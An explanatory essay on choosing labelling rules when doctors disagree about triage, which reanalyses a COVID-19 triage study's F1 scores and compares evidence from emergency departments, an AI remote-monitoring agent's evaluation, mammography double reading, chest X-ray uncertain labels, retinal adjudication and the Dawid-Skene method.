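Even for the risk-averse labels, the second stage had a high F1 of 0.93 for all three doctors, despite having so few hospital cases to learn from. The published numbers suggest that it reached this score by calling almost every patient "GP", although Hasan and colleagues don't say this.

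The paper describes its triage scores as macro-averages, meaning the mean of the separate scores for each level, so a rare level counts as much as a common one. With A and C rounded up, recall is 1.00 and precision is 0.89. But if recall averaged over GP and hospital were 1.00, the model would have found every case at both levels and made no mistakes, so precision would also be 1.00. Rounding can't explain the gap, because missing one of the five hospital cases would reduce the average recall to 0.90 or less.

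The scores therefore seem to describe a single level, and they fit the GP level. If there were 40 GP cases and the model called all 45 patients "GP", its recall would be 40/40 = 1.00 and its precision 40/45 = 0.89. The level is unlikely to be hospital, because a model that found all five hospital cases would have a precision of 5/5 = 1.00 with no false alarms and 5/6 = 0.83 with one, and no number of false alarms gives 0.89.

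The "B and C rounded up" label allows a second test of this reading. It has six hospital cases, and the model trained on it had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.92. A model that called everyone "GP" would get the same scores if there were about 69 GP cases, since 69/(69 + 6) = 0.92.

The paper's text gives neither the number of GP cases nor the size of the test set, but the agreement figures provide a rough estimate. A sent about 23% of patients and C about 14%. Their raw agreement of 77% implies that they both sent about 8.5%, so at least one of them sent about 28.5%, and rounding up labels all of these patients "send". If the test set was a third of the 500 posts, or 167, that makes about 48 patients, of whom five were hospital cases. A third is a reasonable guess because the researchers tested other parts of their system by splitting the data into three. The same calculation for the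 other label sets gives:

| Labels | Estimated "send" cases out of 167 | Hospital cases | Precision if all are called "GP" | Reported precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | 10 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| B | 65 | 12 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| A and B, rounded up | 76 | 14 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| A and C, rounded up | 48 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| B and C, rounded up | 72 | 6 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

All five reported values are within 0.02 of what a model that never recommends hospital would score. Training could plausibly have produced such a model, because the settings Hasan and colleagues list don't include any extra penalty for errors on the rarer level. With so few hospital cases, a support vector machine can then do well by ignoring them.

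The size of the test set remains the main uncertainty. If it held only 100 posts, there would be fewer GP cases, and the reported precision would mean that the model missed about half of the hospital cases instead of nearly all. The scores may also be averages over several runs. The recall of 0.99 with B's labels would require at least 67 GP cases in a single run. But with that many GP cases and only twelve hospital cases, precision could not fall below about 0.85, and the paper reports 0.81. If the scores are averages, the exact counts can't be recovered, and the argument that the scores can't describe the hospital level is weaker.

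If this reading is right, the caution in the risk-averse labels did not affect the model's hospital recommendations. Rounding up added hospital labels to the data, but too few for this classifier to learn from. The high F1 scores would then mostly reflect how common GP cases were, which would also explain why the score is highest for B and C rounded up, where hospital cases make up the smallest share.

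### What the first-stage scores measure

The first-stage scores can be examined in the same way. Suppose that they describe the home level, and compare them with a program that answers "home" for every post. Its recall is 1.00 and its precision equals the share of posts labelled home, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p), where p is that share. Using the estimated home shares of the three doctors gives:

| Doctor | Estimated home share | F1 if every answer is "home" | Reported F1, longer features | Reported F1, shorter features |
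|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 77% | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| B | 61% | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| C | 86% | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

The trained classifiers score no higher than the program that keeps everyone at home. The close match between their scores and the program's also supports the assumption that the reported scores describe the home level. A true macro-average would give the program an F1 below 0.50, because the program would score zero on "send".

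A classifier can have learned something and still have almost the same F1 as the program that labels every post "home". Of 100 posts labelled by B, about 61 would be "home" and 39 "send". With a recall of 0.77 and a precision of 0.73 for "home", the model labels about 64 posts "home" and is right about 47 of them. It therefore wrongly keeps 17 of the 39 "send" patients at home and correctly sends the other 22, while the always-home program sends none of them.

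Of 100 posts, C would label about 86 "home" and 14 "send". The model trained on C's labels has a recall of 0.98 and a precision of 0.85 for "home", so it labels about 99 of the posts "home" and misses almost all of the 14 patients whom C would send. Its F1 is much higher than that of B's model (0.91 against 0.75), but it is nearly useless for finding patients who need care.

The two versions of the three-doctor labels show the same contrast. Rounding the labels down gives a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.99, close to the scores for C. Rounding them up gives 0.70 and 0.76, close to the scores for B. The risk-tolerant model probably keeps nearly everyone at home, while the risk-averse model probably refers many of the patients it should. If so, the risk-averse model is more useful for triage, even though it has a lower F1 and makes more errors when measured against its own labels.

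### Borderline cases in the diagnosis task

Hasan and colleagues faced a similar choice when they trained a second model, to estimate whether each person had COVID-19. They converted the doctors' ratings from 1 to 5 into probabilities with the formula

probability = (rating − 1) / 4

A rating of 1 becomes 0, and a rating of 5 becomes 1. A rating of 3, "uncertain" on the form, becomes 0.5. To turn the probabilities into yes-or-no labels, the researchers had to decide what to do with cases at 0.5. They tried counting them as no COVID, counting them as COVID, and dropping them. As Hasan notes in the thesis, this creates three data sets.

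Like the triage codes, the formula treats the answers as equally spaced, so "likely" becomes a probability of 75% whether or not the doctor meant that.

The F1 scores for the longer list of features were:

| Ratings from | 0.5 counts as no COVID | 0.5 counts as COVID | 0.5 dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| C | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| All three | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

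These are micro-averages, which pool all the posts before calculating the score. When each post has one label, a micro-averaged F1 is the share of posts the model classifies correctly. Most posts were labelled "no COVID", so this measure also favours the common answer.

Counting borderline cases as COVID misses the fewest potential infections, but it gave the lowest score for every doctor and every combination of doctors. Counting them as no COVID, which adds them to the larger group as rounding down does in the triage task, gave higher scores. Dropping them gave the highest score, or tied for it, in all of the seven combinations except B.

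Hasan and colleagues attribute the generally higher scores to the omission of borderline cases. Omitting them can raise a score even if the model hasn't improved. Suppose a test has 80 clear cases and 20 borderline ones, the cases doctors were least sure about. If the model is right about 68 of the clear cases and 10 of the borderline ones, it scores 78% on the full test and 68/80 = 85% without the borderline cases, even though its answers are the same.

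## Whether to round up, round down or take the middle opinion

Developers can't use F1 to settle which labelling rule to use, because it gives a missed patient and a needless referral the same weight, and the argument is mostly about how to weigh those two errors. The argument for rounding up is that a missed emergency does far more harm than a wasted visit. But needless referrals take staff and beds from other patients, which is the argument for rounding down. Majority vote and the median suit developers who don't want any single doctor to determine the label.

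### The cost ratio behind each rule

Take one decision, whether to keep a patient at home or send them for care. Let p be the probability that sending is right, C_under the cost of keeping home a patient who needed care, and C_over the cost of sending one who didn't. Keeping the patient at home has an expected cost of p × C_under, and sending them has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_over. Sending is cheaper when

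p > C_over / (C_over + C_under)

In the earlier heart attack example, one doctor thought a miss was as bad as 20 needless trips, and another thought it was as bad as five. Their thresholds are 1/21 (about 5%) and 1/6 (about 17%), which is why they disagreed about a patient with a 10% risk.

The simplest way to apply the formula to a panel is to treat the share of doctors who vote to send as p. With three doctors, one vote gives p = 1/3, which reaches the threshold if under-triage is at least twice as bad as over-triage. Taking the ceiling makes sense only under that condition, because one vote is then enough to send the patient when the doctors are choosing between neighbouring levels. Taking the floor requires all three votes, so the patient stays at home even when p = 2/3, which makes sense only if under-triage is less than half as bad as over-triage.

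More generally, a rule that requires k votes out of n implies that

(n − k) / k ≤ C_under / C_over ≤ (n − k + 1) / (k − 1)

with no upper limit when k = 1. The implied ratios are:

| Doctors | One vote is enough (ceiling) | Majority | All votes needed (floor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 or more | 0.5 to 2 | 0.5 or less |
| 5 | 4 or more | 0.67 to 1.5 | 0.25 or less |
| 9 | 8 or more | 0.8 to 1.25 | 0.125 or less |

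On this reading, majority vote assumes that the two errors are about equally harmful. The larger the panel, the closer to equal the harms must be for majority vote to be the right rule.

With three triage levels, rounding in one direction also gives the same relative weight to over-triage and under-triage at both steps, from home to GP and from GP to hospital. The relative consequences of these errors probably differ between the steps. A needless GP appointment is cheaper than a needless trip to hospital, and a GP who sees a seriously ill patient can still refer them. A developer could instead round up at one step and take the majority opinion at the other.

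### Why a share of votes isn't a probability

A doctor who votes has already weighed the harm of a miss against that of a needless trip. Suppose three doctors all put a patient's risk at 10%, but one equates a miss with 20 needless trips and the other two equate it with five. Only the first votes to send the patient, so the vote share is 33%, although nobody thinks the risk is above 10%. Rounding up then adds caution to votes that already include it. If all three had equated a miss with five trips, the vote share would be zero and the risk would still be 10%.

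Vote shares can also mislead when few patients need care. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients need it, and each doctor independently judges 80% of patients correctly, whether or not they need care. Exactly one of three doctors will vote to send 9.6 of the 100 patients who need care and 345.6 of the 900 who don't. A single vote therefore means a probability of 9.6 / (9.6 + 345.6), or 2.7%. The same calculation for each number of votes gives:

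| Votes to send | Vote share | Probability that sending is right | Sending pays if a miss costs at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.2% | 576 needless referrals |
| 1 | 33% | 2.7% | 36 needless referrals |
| 2 | 67% | 31% | 2.25 needless referrals |
| 3 | 100% | 88% | 0.14 needless referrals |

Under these assumptions, rounding up is the best of the three rules only if a miss is at least as bad as 36 needless referrals, and rounding down is best only if a miss is no worse than 2.25 needless referrals. Majority vote is best between those values, including for the doctor who considers a missed heart attack as bad as 20 needless referrals.

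These numbers depend heavily on how accurate the doctors are. If each doctor finds 60% of the patients who need care and wrongly sends 5% of the others, a single vote to send means a 19% probability that the patient needs care, and taking the ceiling makes sense once a miss is about four times as bad as a needless referral. One vote to send is therefore stronger evidence when it comes from doctors who rarely send patients needlessly. Doctors reading the same short text probably also make some of the same mistakes, so a unanimous vote is less reliable than the table suggests.

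### The case for rounding up

The main reason for rounding up is that a doctor at the hospital can correct the mistake of sending a patient there needlessly, while a patient who stays at home may not get a second assessment until they are much sicker. This difference is greatest for advice given to people at home.

Even inside a hospital, where staff can still notice a patient getting worse, under-triage can delay care. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* is a study of 5,929 patients at 21 emergency departments in northern California. Each had one of three dangerous conditions: bleeding around the brain (subarachnoid haemorrhage), a tear in the wall of the aorta, or a major heart attack. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* classed 36.7% of them as under-triaged, using the treatment they went on to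 need instead of doctors' opinions. After adjustment for age, vital signs and other differences, the typical times from arrival were:

| Condition | Step | Correctly triaged | Under-triaged | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding around the brain | Order for a head scan | 12.8 min | 15.2 min | 2.4 min |
| Bleeding around the brain | Order for blood pressure drugs | 85.0 min | 118.3 min | 33.3 min |
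| Aortic tear | Order for a chest scan | 37.2 min | 46.1 min | 8.9 min |
| Aortic tear | Order for a beta-blocker | 30.7 min | 48.3 min | 17.6 min |
| Aortic tear | Leaving the emergency department | 295 min | 359 min | 64 min |

(The paper's abstract swaps the two drug delays.) For heart attacks, the differences were under a minute, probably because nurses in these departments give patients with possible heart attacks a rapid electrocardiogram whatever their triage level.

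The researchers didn't measure deaths or other outcomes, and they note that a delay of 2.4 minutes may not matter clinically. The extra hour for aortic tears probably matters more. If surgery was delayed by that hour, the death rates cited in the paper, 0.5% to 2% per hour, would imply about one additional death for every 50 to 200 under-triaged patients with a tear close to the heart. The heart attack result suggests that a good safety net can make under-triage much less harmful, but a person who follows an app's advice to stay at home doesn't have one.

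The other argument for rounding up is that one doctor may notice something the rest overlook. Breast screening provides direct evidence, because two readers usually examine each mammogram and follow-up later shows who had cancer. *Screening-detected breast cancers*, a study of about a million Norwegian screenings, found that 23.6% of the cancers detected at screening (1,326 of 5,611) were in women whose two readers had disagreed. A rule that required both readers to flag the mammogram would have missed these cancers.

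Such patients may be common in triage too, because serious illness often lacks its textbook symptom. In the Californian study, only 46% of the patients with bleeding around the brain had headache among their main complaints, and only 48% of those with an aortic tear had chest pain.

### The case for rounding down

When symptoms are atypical, rounding up also over-triages many patients, because many people with vague symptoms have nothing serious. The Californian researchers write that making sure no patient with a possible brain bleed or aortic tear is under-triaged would overwhelm emergency departments.

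Crowding harms other patients. Sax and colleagues cite research linking long emergency waits to higher risks of death and hospital admission. *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index*, a study from Brazil, describes the effects of over-triage as indirect but possibly "equally harmful". If a needless referral delays care for someone seriously ill, C_over includes part of the harm to that person, and the cost ratio falls.

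This argument can be strong when capacity is fixed. Take the earlier example, in which doctors judge 80% of patients correctly, and suppose the hospital has room for 60 of the 1,000 patients. Rounding down sends 58, of whom 51 need care. Rounding up sends 538, of whom 99 need care. That is nearly everyone who needs it, but patients with one vote get the same label as patients with three. If the hospital can't tell the 538 apart and fills its 60 places at random, only about 11 of the patients it treats will need care. In practice, nurses at the door would sort the arrivals again, which takes time but prevents a result this bad.

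Remote monitoring can produce too many alerts in practice. *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) describes trials of home monitoring for heart failure patients. In one, the average patient triggered 35 alerts over six months that required staff to make contact, and the programme didn't significantly reduce deaths or readmissions. Kim and colleagues blame the volume of alerts and the lack of a set procedure for responding to them. When they applied simple fixed limits to 500 readings from their own patients, 55.8% were marked as urgent.

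Scarce capacity justifies rounding down only if needless referrals do a lot of harm. If a vote share were a probability, rounding down would make sense only when over-triage does more than twice as much harm as under-triage, which is hard to defend for a possible stroke. It is easier to defend for a sore throat, where missing a GP appointment does little harm and the patient can call again. In most of the disputed posts in the study by Hasan and colleagues, the doctors were probably split between home and GP, where the case for rounding down is strongest. But the same rule removed every hospital label from the three-doctor test set.

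### The case for the middle opinion

When two of three doctors agree, the median and the majority vote both follow them, whatever the third doctor says. This helps when the third doctor's vote reflects habit more than the patient. In the study by Hasan and colleagues, doctor B probably sent about 39% of patients for care and doctor C about 14%. B's habit strongly influences the labels if they are rounded up, and C's does if they are rounded down.

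A lone vote may also be noise. Kim and colleagues had six clinicians each grade 20 readings more than once. The least consistent clinician gave matching grades to 11 of the 20, and the most consistent to 19. A vote that a doctor might not repeat the following week is a weak basis for either sending a patient to hospital or keeping one at home.

Taking the middle opinion makes a label less dependent on one doctor, but the label still depends on which doctors the developer recruits. Morrill, Qirko and colleagues (2021), in *A Machine Learning Methodology for Identification and Triage of Heart Failure Exacerbations*, asked eight specialists to judge the same 100 simulated patients. One specialist thought 87.5% of the cases needed medical attention, and another thought only 34% did. A panel of three doctors like the first would produce cautious labels whether the developer rounded up, rounded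 down or took the middle opinion.

It also overrules the dissenting doctor when that doctor is right. The remote-monitoring study provides some evidence on how often this happens.

### Majority labels in a remote-monitoring study

Kim and colleagues tested Sentinel, an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It triages blood pressure, oxygen and weight readings that patients with chronic illnesses send from home. AnsibleHealth, which built Sentinel, funded the study and employed its authors. Three physicians and three nurse practitioners graded 500 readings, with three of the six clinicians grading each one. They chose from emergency (contact the patient within an hour), urgent (within 24 hours), monitor (review within 14 days) and not an issue.

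All three clinicians agreed on only 42.8% of readings. Kim and colleagues used the majority grade as the reference and dropped 33 readings on which all three differed. The dropped readings are important because three different grades out of four must include "urgent" or "emergency", so for each one at least one clinician wanted the patient contacted within a day. Sentinel rated 22 of the 33 as urgent or emergency, but the main results exclude these ratings.

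Kim and colleagues also scored Sentinel against the most urgent grade that any of the three clinicians gave, which is the maximum rule. They report only percentages for this comparison, but the percentages and Sentinel's 166 alerts fit just one set of counts:

| Reference | Readings | Urgent or emergency | Found by Sentinel | Missed | Needless alerts | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
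| Majority grade | 467 | 104 | 92 | 12 | 52 | 88.5% | 85.7% |
| Most urgent grade | 500 | 175 | 140 | 35 | 26 | 80.0% | 92.0% |

Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of non-urgent readings for which Sentinel gives no alert. Sentinel's answers are the same in both rows, but under the more cautious reference it misses nearly three times as many urgent readings and gives half as many needless alerts. The counts also imply that in 26 of the 52 needless alerts in the first row, one of the three clinicians had wanted the patient contacted within a day.

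Rounding down would also have downgraded 16 of the 24 readings that a majority of clinicians called an "emergency" in Kim and colleagues' study. The study compared each clinician with the other two whenever those two agreed. In 40 comparisons the other two said "emergency", and the clinician under test agreed in 24. These counts imply that 24 readings had an emergency majority and that all three clinicians chose "emergency" for only eight of them.

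Measured against the majority, Sentinel over-triaged 105 readings and under-triaged 38. In 17 of the 105, its level was at least two above the majority's. Two physicians re-graded these 17 independently and then settled their differences by discussion:

| Verdict | First physician | Second physician | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least as urgent as Sentinel's level | 7 | 11 | 11 |
| Between the majority's level and Sentinel's | 8 | 5 | 6 |
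| Same as the majority's level | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The majority had graded nine of the 17 "not an issue", but neither physician gave any of the nine that grade. One of these was a weight reading of 72 kg from an 87-year-old woman with a history of fluid retention who had left hospital the day before. She had gained about five kilograms in two days. Sentinel and one physician graded it "urgent", and the other physician graded it "emergency".

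This suggests that a majority of three clinicians can seriously underrate a patient's urgency. The outvoted clinician's grade was often closer to Sentinel's. Kim and colleagues report that Sentinel's grade was two or more levels above every clinician's in only six readings, so in at least 11 of the 17, one clinician had given a more urgent grade than the other two.

The review can't show how often the majority is wrong, because the physicians looked only at cases where Sentinel was far more cautious. They saw Sentinel's full reasoning before grading, which could have persuaded them. Nobody reviewed the 38 cases of under-triage, where a second look might have favoured the majority, and no physician re-graded the 88 cases of over-triage by a single level. Clinicians typically spent between 7 and 28 seconds on each reading, so haste may explain some of the majority's errors, and more careful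 grading might fix those without changing the voting rule.

### Two earlier panels

Older studies had similar problems with majority labels. In *Human- Versus Machine Learning–Based Triage Using Digitalized Patient Histories in Primary Care*, Entezarjou, Edstedt Bonamy and colleagues (2020) trained a simple statistical model on 300 Swedish patient questionnaires labelled by one experienced doctor. After excluding six cases without a majority, they tested it on 276 others, using the majority vote of five doctors as the reference. The model correctly classified 74% of the non-urgent cases (138 of 186) but only 42% of the urgent ones (38 of 90).

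Overall, the model was right in 64% of cases, while calling every patient non-urgent would have been right in 67%. The labels may have been as much of a problem as the model. The average kappa between pairs of doctors on the panel was 0.20, and when the experienced doctor labelled 50 questionnaires again, 22% of the answers changed. Entezarjou and colleagues conclude that such low agreement limits the use of human decisions as a reference. A majority vote always produces a definite label, even when five other doctors might well have produced a different one.

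Morrill and colleagues describe their heart failure panel as nine specialists, but the ninth vote came from the algorithm under test. With that vote included, the algorithm matched the panel's triage level in 89% of cases, and the best doctor matched it in 83%. Without it, the figures were 83% and 77%. The doctors had a similar advantage, since each had also voted. Ties went to the more serious level, as they do for AI answers in *AcuityBench*, so this majority rule was slightly cautious. Even with eight other votes, adding the ninth changed the label in an average of 5.2% of cases.

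### Chest X-rays with uncertain labels

None of these studies trained models on different labels and then tested them all against the same reference, the comparison missing from the COVID-19 study. Chest X-ray researchers have made this comparison, although their labels were uncertain for a different reason.

Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) collected 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients for *CheXpert*. Software used the radiologists' reports to label each of 14 findings as positive, negative or uncertain. Phrases such as "possible atelectasis" (a partly collapsed lung) counted as uncertain. The researchers trained the same type of neural network several times, counting uncertain labels as positive, counting them as negative, leaving them out, or treating them as a separate category. They tested every version on the same 200 studies against the majority opinion of three radiologists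 who looked at the images.

The results below are AUCs. An AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with the finding than to a random patient without it, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Finding | Uncertain labels | Counted as positive | Counted as negative | Left out | Separate category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 15.7% | 0.858 | 0.811 | 0.818 | 0.821 |
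| Enlarged heart | 3.5% | 0.832 | 0.840 | 0.828 | 0.854 |
| Consolidation | 12.8% | 0.899 | 0.932 | 0.938 | 0.937 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 6.2% | 0.941 | 0.929 | 0.934 | 0.928 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 5.0% | 0.934 | 0.931 | 0.928 | 0.936 |

Counting uncertain labels as positive worked best for atelectasis and worst for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the lung's air spaces. For atelectasis, the advantage over counting them as negative was statistically significant (p = 0.03). For consolidation, even the largest difference between methods wasn't significant, so the results only suggest that counting uncertain labels as positive is worse there.

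Irvin and colleagues have a plausible explanation for why rounding up helped with atelectasis but not with consolidation. Radiologists often write that findings "may represent atelectasis versus consolidation", and the software marks both as uncertain. When the panel looked at such images, it often decided that the patient had atelectasis and not consolidation. Rounding both up to positive therefore made the atelectasis labels more accurate and the consolidation labels less accurate.

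For an enlarged heart, treating uncertain labels as a separate category gave the best score, significantly better than leaving them out. Many of these labels came from phrases such as "stable cardiac contours", which could describe a normal heart or an enlarged one, so neither rounding up nor rounding down suited them. *Chest X-ray Classification using Deep Convolution Models on Low-resolution images* (2025) still works from the options that Irvin and colleagues set out.

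For triage, this suggests choosing the rule separately for each type of complaint, based on how disputed cases of that type usually turn out. Rounding up makes labels more accurate as well as more cautious for chest pain if most patients with a split vote need care, but it makes labels less accurate for rashes if most such patients don't. A developer can check how disputed cases turn out by having a stronger panel review a sample of them or by following up the patients.

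This comparison applies only partly to triage. An uncertain label in that study usually means that one radiologist hedged, while a split triage vote can come from three confident doctors who disagree. AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so a model trained on rounded-up labels could give everyone a higher score and send more people to hospital with the same AUC. Irvin and colleagues also had only 200 test studies, which they used both to choose the best saved versions of each model and to compare the methods.

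### Two readers for every mammogram

Mammography is closer to a triage panel, because the disagreement is between two people making the same decision. Two readers assess each mammogram, and the screening programme needs a rule for when only one of them wants to recall the woman for further tests. If the programme recalls her anyway, it is using the ceiling. Otherwise, the readers can discuss the case until they agree, or a third reader can decide, which screening programmes call arbitration. Mammography studies compare these rules and don't train any model, but they can use later events to check how often a lone vote for recall was right, which triage studies can rarely do.

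The European Commission's breast cancer initiative, ECIBC, points out that recalling every woman flagged by either reader necessarily lowers specificity. The number of needless recalls for each extra cancer found depends on the programme.

Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009), in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, followed 106,093 Dutch mammograms for two years. Two radiologists read each one and discussed any disagreement. This process led to 1,448 referrals and found 68.6% of the cancers. Referring every woman flagged by either radiologist would have led to 1,473 referrals and found 68.8%. The results were so similar partly because the second radiologist could see the first one's opinion, which probably prevented many disagreements. The consensus rule also favored referral, since a woman was referred if either radiologist still wanted it after the discussion.

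Two radiographers, who take the images, had also read each mammogram. Radiologists reviewed the 713 women flagged only by radiographers and referred 122 of them. Referring all 713 would have found another 28 cancers. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 screenings. The second radiologist, who didn't know the first one's opinion, added 612 recalls and found 82 more cancers.

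| Change of rule | Additional recalls | Additional cancers | Needless recalls per additional cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the recalls of a second, blinded radiologist | 612 | 82 | 6.5 |
| Refer if either radiologist says so, without consensus | 25 | 2 | 11.5 |
| Refer everyone flagged by radiographers, without review | 591 | 28 | 20 |

The last column estimates each change's break-even point, expressed as the number of needless recalls that would be as bad as one missed cancer. For instance, referring everyone radiographers flag is worthwhile only if a missed cancer is at least as bad as 20 needless recalls. The figure in the second row is based on just two cancers, so it is very uncertain.

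In the Norwegian study, acting on a single vote would have meant many more false alarms for each cancer found. The two readers disagreed on 54,447 screenings, and 1,326 of these (2.4%) led to a cancer diagnosis after recall. When both readers flagged the mammogram, the figure was about 20%. If vote shares were probabilities, these figures would be 50% and 100%. The votes still put the women in the right order of risk, but the vote shares greatly overstated that risk.

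Consensus meetings dismissed 40,312 of the Norwegian screenings, and 117 of these women developed cancer before their next screening. Recalling all of them would have meant at least 340 needless recalls for each of these cancers, even if every one had been detectable at the time. This leaves out cancers found in later screening rounds. At least one reader flagged about 7% of the Norwegian screenings, while at least one radiologist flagged about 1.4% of the Dutch ones. That probably explains much of the difference in needless recalls per cancer, since one reader's flag is weaker evidence when that reader flags many women.

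The same should hold for triage doctors. In the COVID-19 study, C appears to have sent far fewer patients than B, so a patient whom only C would send probably needs care more often than one whom only B would send. Rounding up treats the two votes equally. Before choosing a rule, a developer could at least count how often each doctor chooses each level, which requires no outcome data. The screening ratios don't apply to triage, because serious illness may be more common among people who ask for triage, and a patient wrongly kept at home can deteriorate within hours.

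Consensus and arbitration reduce needless recalls, but they can also lead readers to dismiss real cancers. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* cites research in which, compared with single reading, double reading raised the recall rate without consensus or arbitration and lowered it with either. Taylor and Potts (2008), in *Two systematic reviews to compare effects of double reading and computer-aided detection*, also found that arbitration lowers the recall rate, and prefer it for that reason. Duijm, Groenewoud and colleagues (2004), in *Independent Double Reading of Screening Mammograms in the Netherlands*, warn that a panel may dismiss lesions that later prove malignant.

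Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues, in *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader*, tested a compromise on 84,927 mammograms. They found that using a third reader only for disputed recalls in the low-suspicion category BI-RADS 0 would lower the recall rate without lowering cancer detection or sensitivity. A triage developer could similarly label a case "hospital" if any doctor votes for it, and use the majority opinion when the dispute is only between home and a GP. This would keep the protection of rounding up where a miss is most dangerous, without sending patients to a GP for every sore throat that doctors disagree about.

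## Settling the disagreement before training

Rounding, majority vote and the median all treat the doctors' first answers as final. But a doctor who overlooked a symptom might change their answer once a colleague pointed it out, and a developer could give less weight to a doctor who is often wrong. On this view, developers can usually find a better answer to a disputed case with more work, so they don't need a rounding rule.

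### How adjudication works

Adjudication means settling a disputed case by discussion or by asking another expert, as breast screening programmes do. Researchers usually regard discussion until everyone agrees as the best standard, but *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) says they had rarely compared it with the alternatives.

*Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a test of AI on the records of patients with a cancer of the bone marrow, relies on a senior doctor:

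1. Two annotators independently answer each question about a patient, and either can abstain.
2. If they agree, their answer becomes the reference standard.
3. If they give different answers, or only one of them answers, a senior haematologist sees both responses side by side, with the evidence each annotator selected, and gives the final answer.
4. If both annotators abstain, or the haematologist abstains too, the researchers drop the question.

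Seeing both responses helps the haematologist find evidence that one annotator missed, but it may also steer the decision toward one of the two answers.

### Majority votes and consensus in eye screening

Krause and colleagues compared majority votes with full consensus on photographs of the retina. Doctors grade diabetic damage to the retina as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative (the most advanced stage). Three retina specialists independently graded 1,813 photographs that were clear enough to assess, then discussed every one they disagreed on. Three ophthalmologists also graded the photographs but took no part in the discussion. The table compares the original grades with the specialists' final consensus, counting moderate or worse damage as disease.

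| Grades | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist 1 | 74.6% | 99.1% |
| Specialist 2 | 74.4% | 99.3% |
| Specialist 3 | 82.1% | 99.3% |
| Majority of the three specialists | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Majority of the three ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 98.1% |

The majority vote missed disease more often than it wrongly reported it. After discussion, the specialists found disease in 210 photographs. The majority vote on their original grades had missed 25 of these and had wrongly reported disease in 10 of the other 1,603. Across all five grades, discussion raised the majority's grade in 97 photographs and lowered it in 16.

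A retina specialist also examined the causes of the 193 differences between the ophthalmologists' majority and the consensus. The most common cause, in 69 photographs, was a missed microaneurysm (a tiny bulge in a blood vessel). The consensus grade was higher in 63 of these. Another 39 differences were about whether a mark was real damage or an artefact, such as dust on the lens, and the consensus grade was lower in 33 of those. Always rounding up, or always rounding down, would correct one kind of mistake and make the other worse. In a discussion, a doctor who recognises the mark can show the others what it is.

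Rounding up would still have found much of the missed disease. The specialists discussed only photographs on which their grades differed, so at least one had disagreed with the majority about each of the 25 missed cases. In most of these, that specialist had probably reported moderate or worse damage. Accepting any such report would have produced more false alarms than the majority's 10, but no more than the sum of the three specialists' false alarm rates, which is 0.9% + 0.7% + 0.7% = 2.3%, or about 37 photographs.

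These figures also depend on the consensus being correct. If all three specialists made the same mistake, they never discussed the photograph, so the mistake stayed in the reference standard.

The evidence that adjudicated labels improve a trained model is weaker. Krause and colleagues trained a neural network on about 1.6 million photographs with ordinary grades. They used adjudicated grades only to test the model and, on another 3,737 photographs, to choose settings such as image resolution. The AUC for moderate or worse disease, measured against the consensus, was 0.942 for an earlier model and 0.986 for the new one. But the new model also had more training data, sharper images and a newer design, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the adjudicated grades contributed. Krause and colleagues leave training on adjudicated grades to future work.

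The adjudicated grades did make the benefit of higher-resolution images easier to see. The earlier model used images 299 pixels wide, in which a microaneurysm could be smaller than a pixel. When the researchers raised the resolution, the AUC for mild or worse disease rose by only about 1% against the majority grades, but from 0.952 to 0.984 against the adjudicated grades. A developer who tested only against majority grades might have kept the lower resolution.

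### Estimating each doctor's error rates

Discussion takes time, and the doctors may no longer be available. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, offer a statistical alternative that estimates each doctor's error rates and each case's true level together, without knowing any true level in advance.

If we knew the true levels, we could count how often each doctor was wrong. If we knew the error rates, we could work out how probable each level was for a given case:

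P(true level is k, given the answers) ∝ π(k) × θ₁(k, a₁) × θ₂(k, a₂) × θ₃(k, a₃)

π(k) is the share of cases whose true level is k, a₁ is the first doctor's answer, and θ₁(k, a₁) is the probability that the first doctor gives that answer when the true level is k. The sign ∝ means the results still need scaling to add up to 1 across the levels. The algorithm alternates between the two calculations until the results stop changing. It starts from a first guess at the true levels, and *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) uses the majority vote.

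Suppose doctors X, Y and Z choose between home and send for 25 patients, and Z is more cautious than the other two:

| X | Y | Z | Patients | Majority | Probability of "send" after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Home | Home | 10 | Home | 0% |
| Send | Home | Home | 2 | Home | 0% |
| Home | Send | Home | 2 | Home | 0% |
| Home | Home | Send | 6 | Home | 4% |
| Send | Home | Send | 1 | Send | 60% |
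| Home | Send | Send | 1 | Send | 60% |
| Send | Send | Send | 3 | Send | 98% |

The majority vote labels 20 patients "home" and five "send". X and Y each choose "send" for two of the 20 "home" patients (10%) and four of the five "send" patients (80%). Z chooses "send" for six of the 20 (30%) and all of the five (100%).

The algorithm then uses these rates to reconsider each patient. For the patient whom X and Z would send and Y would keep at home, the calculation is:

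Send: 0.20 × 0.80 × 0.20 × 1.00 = 0.0320

Home: 0.80 × 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.0216

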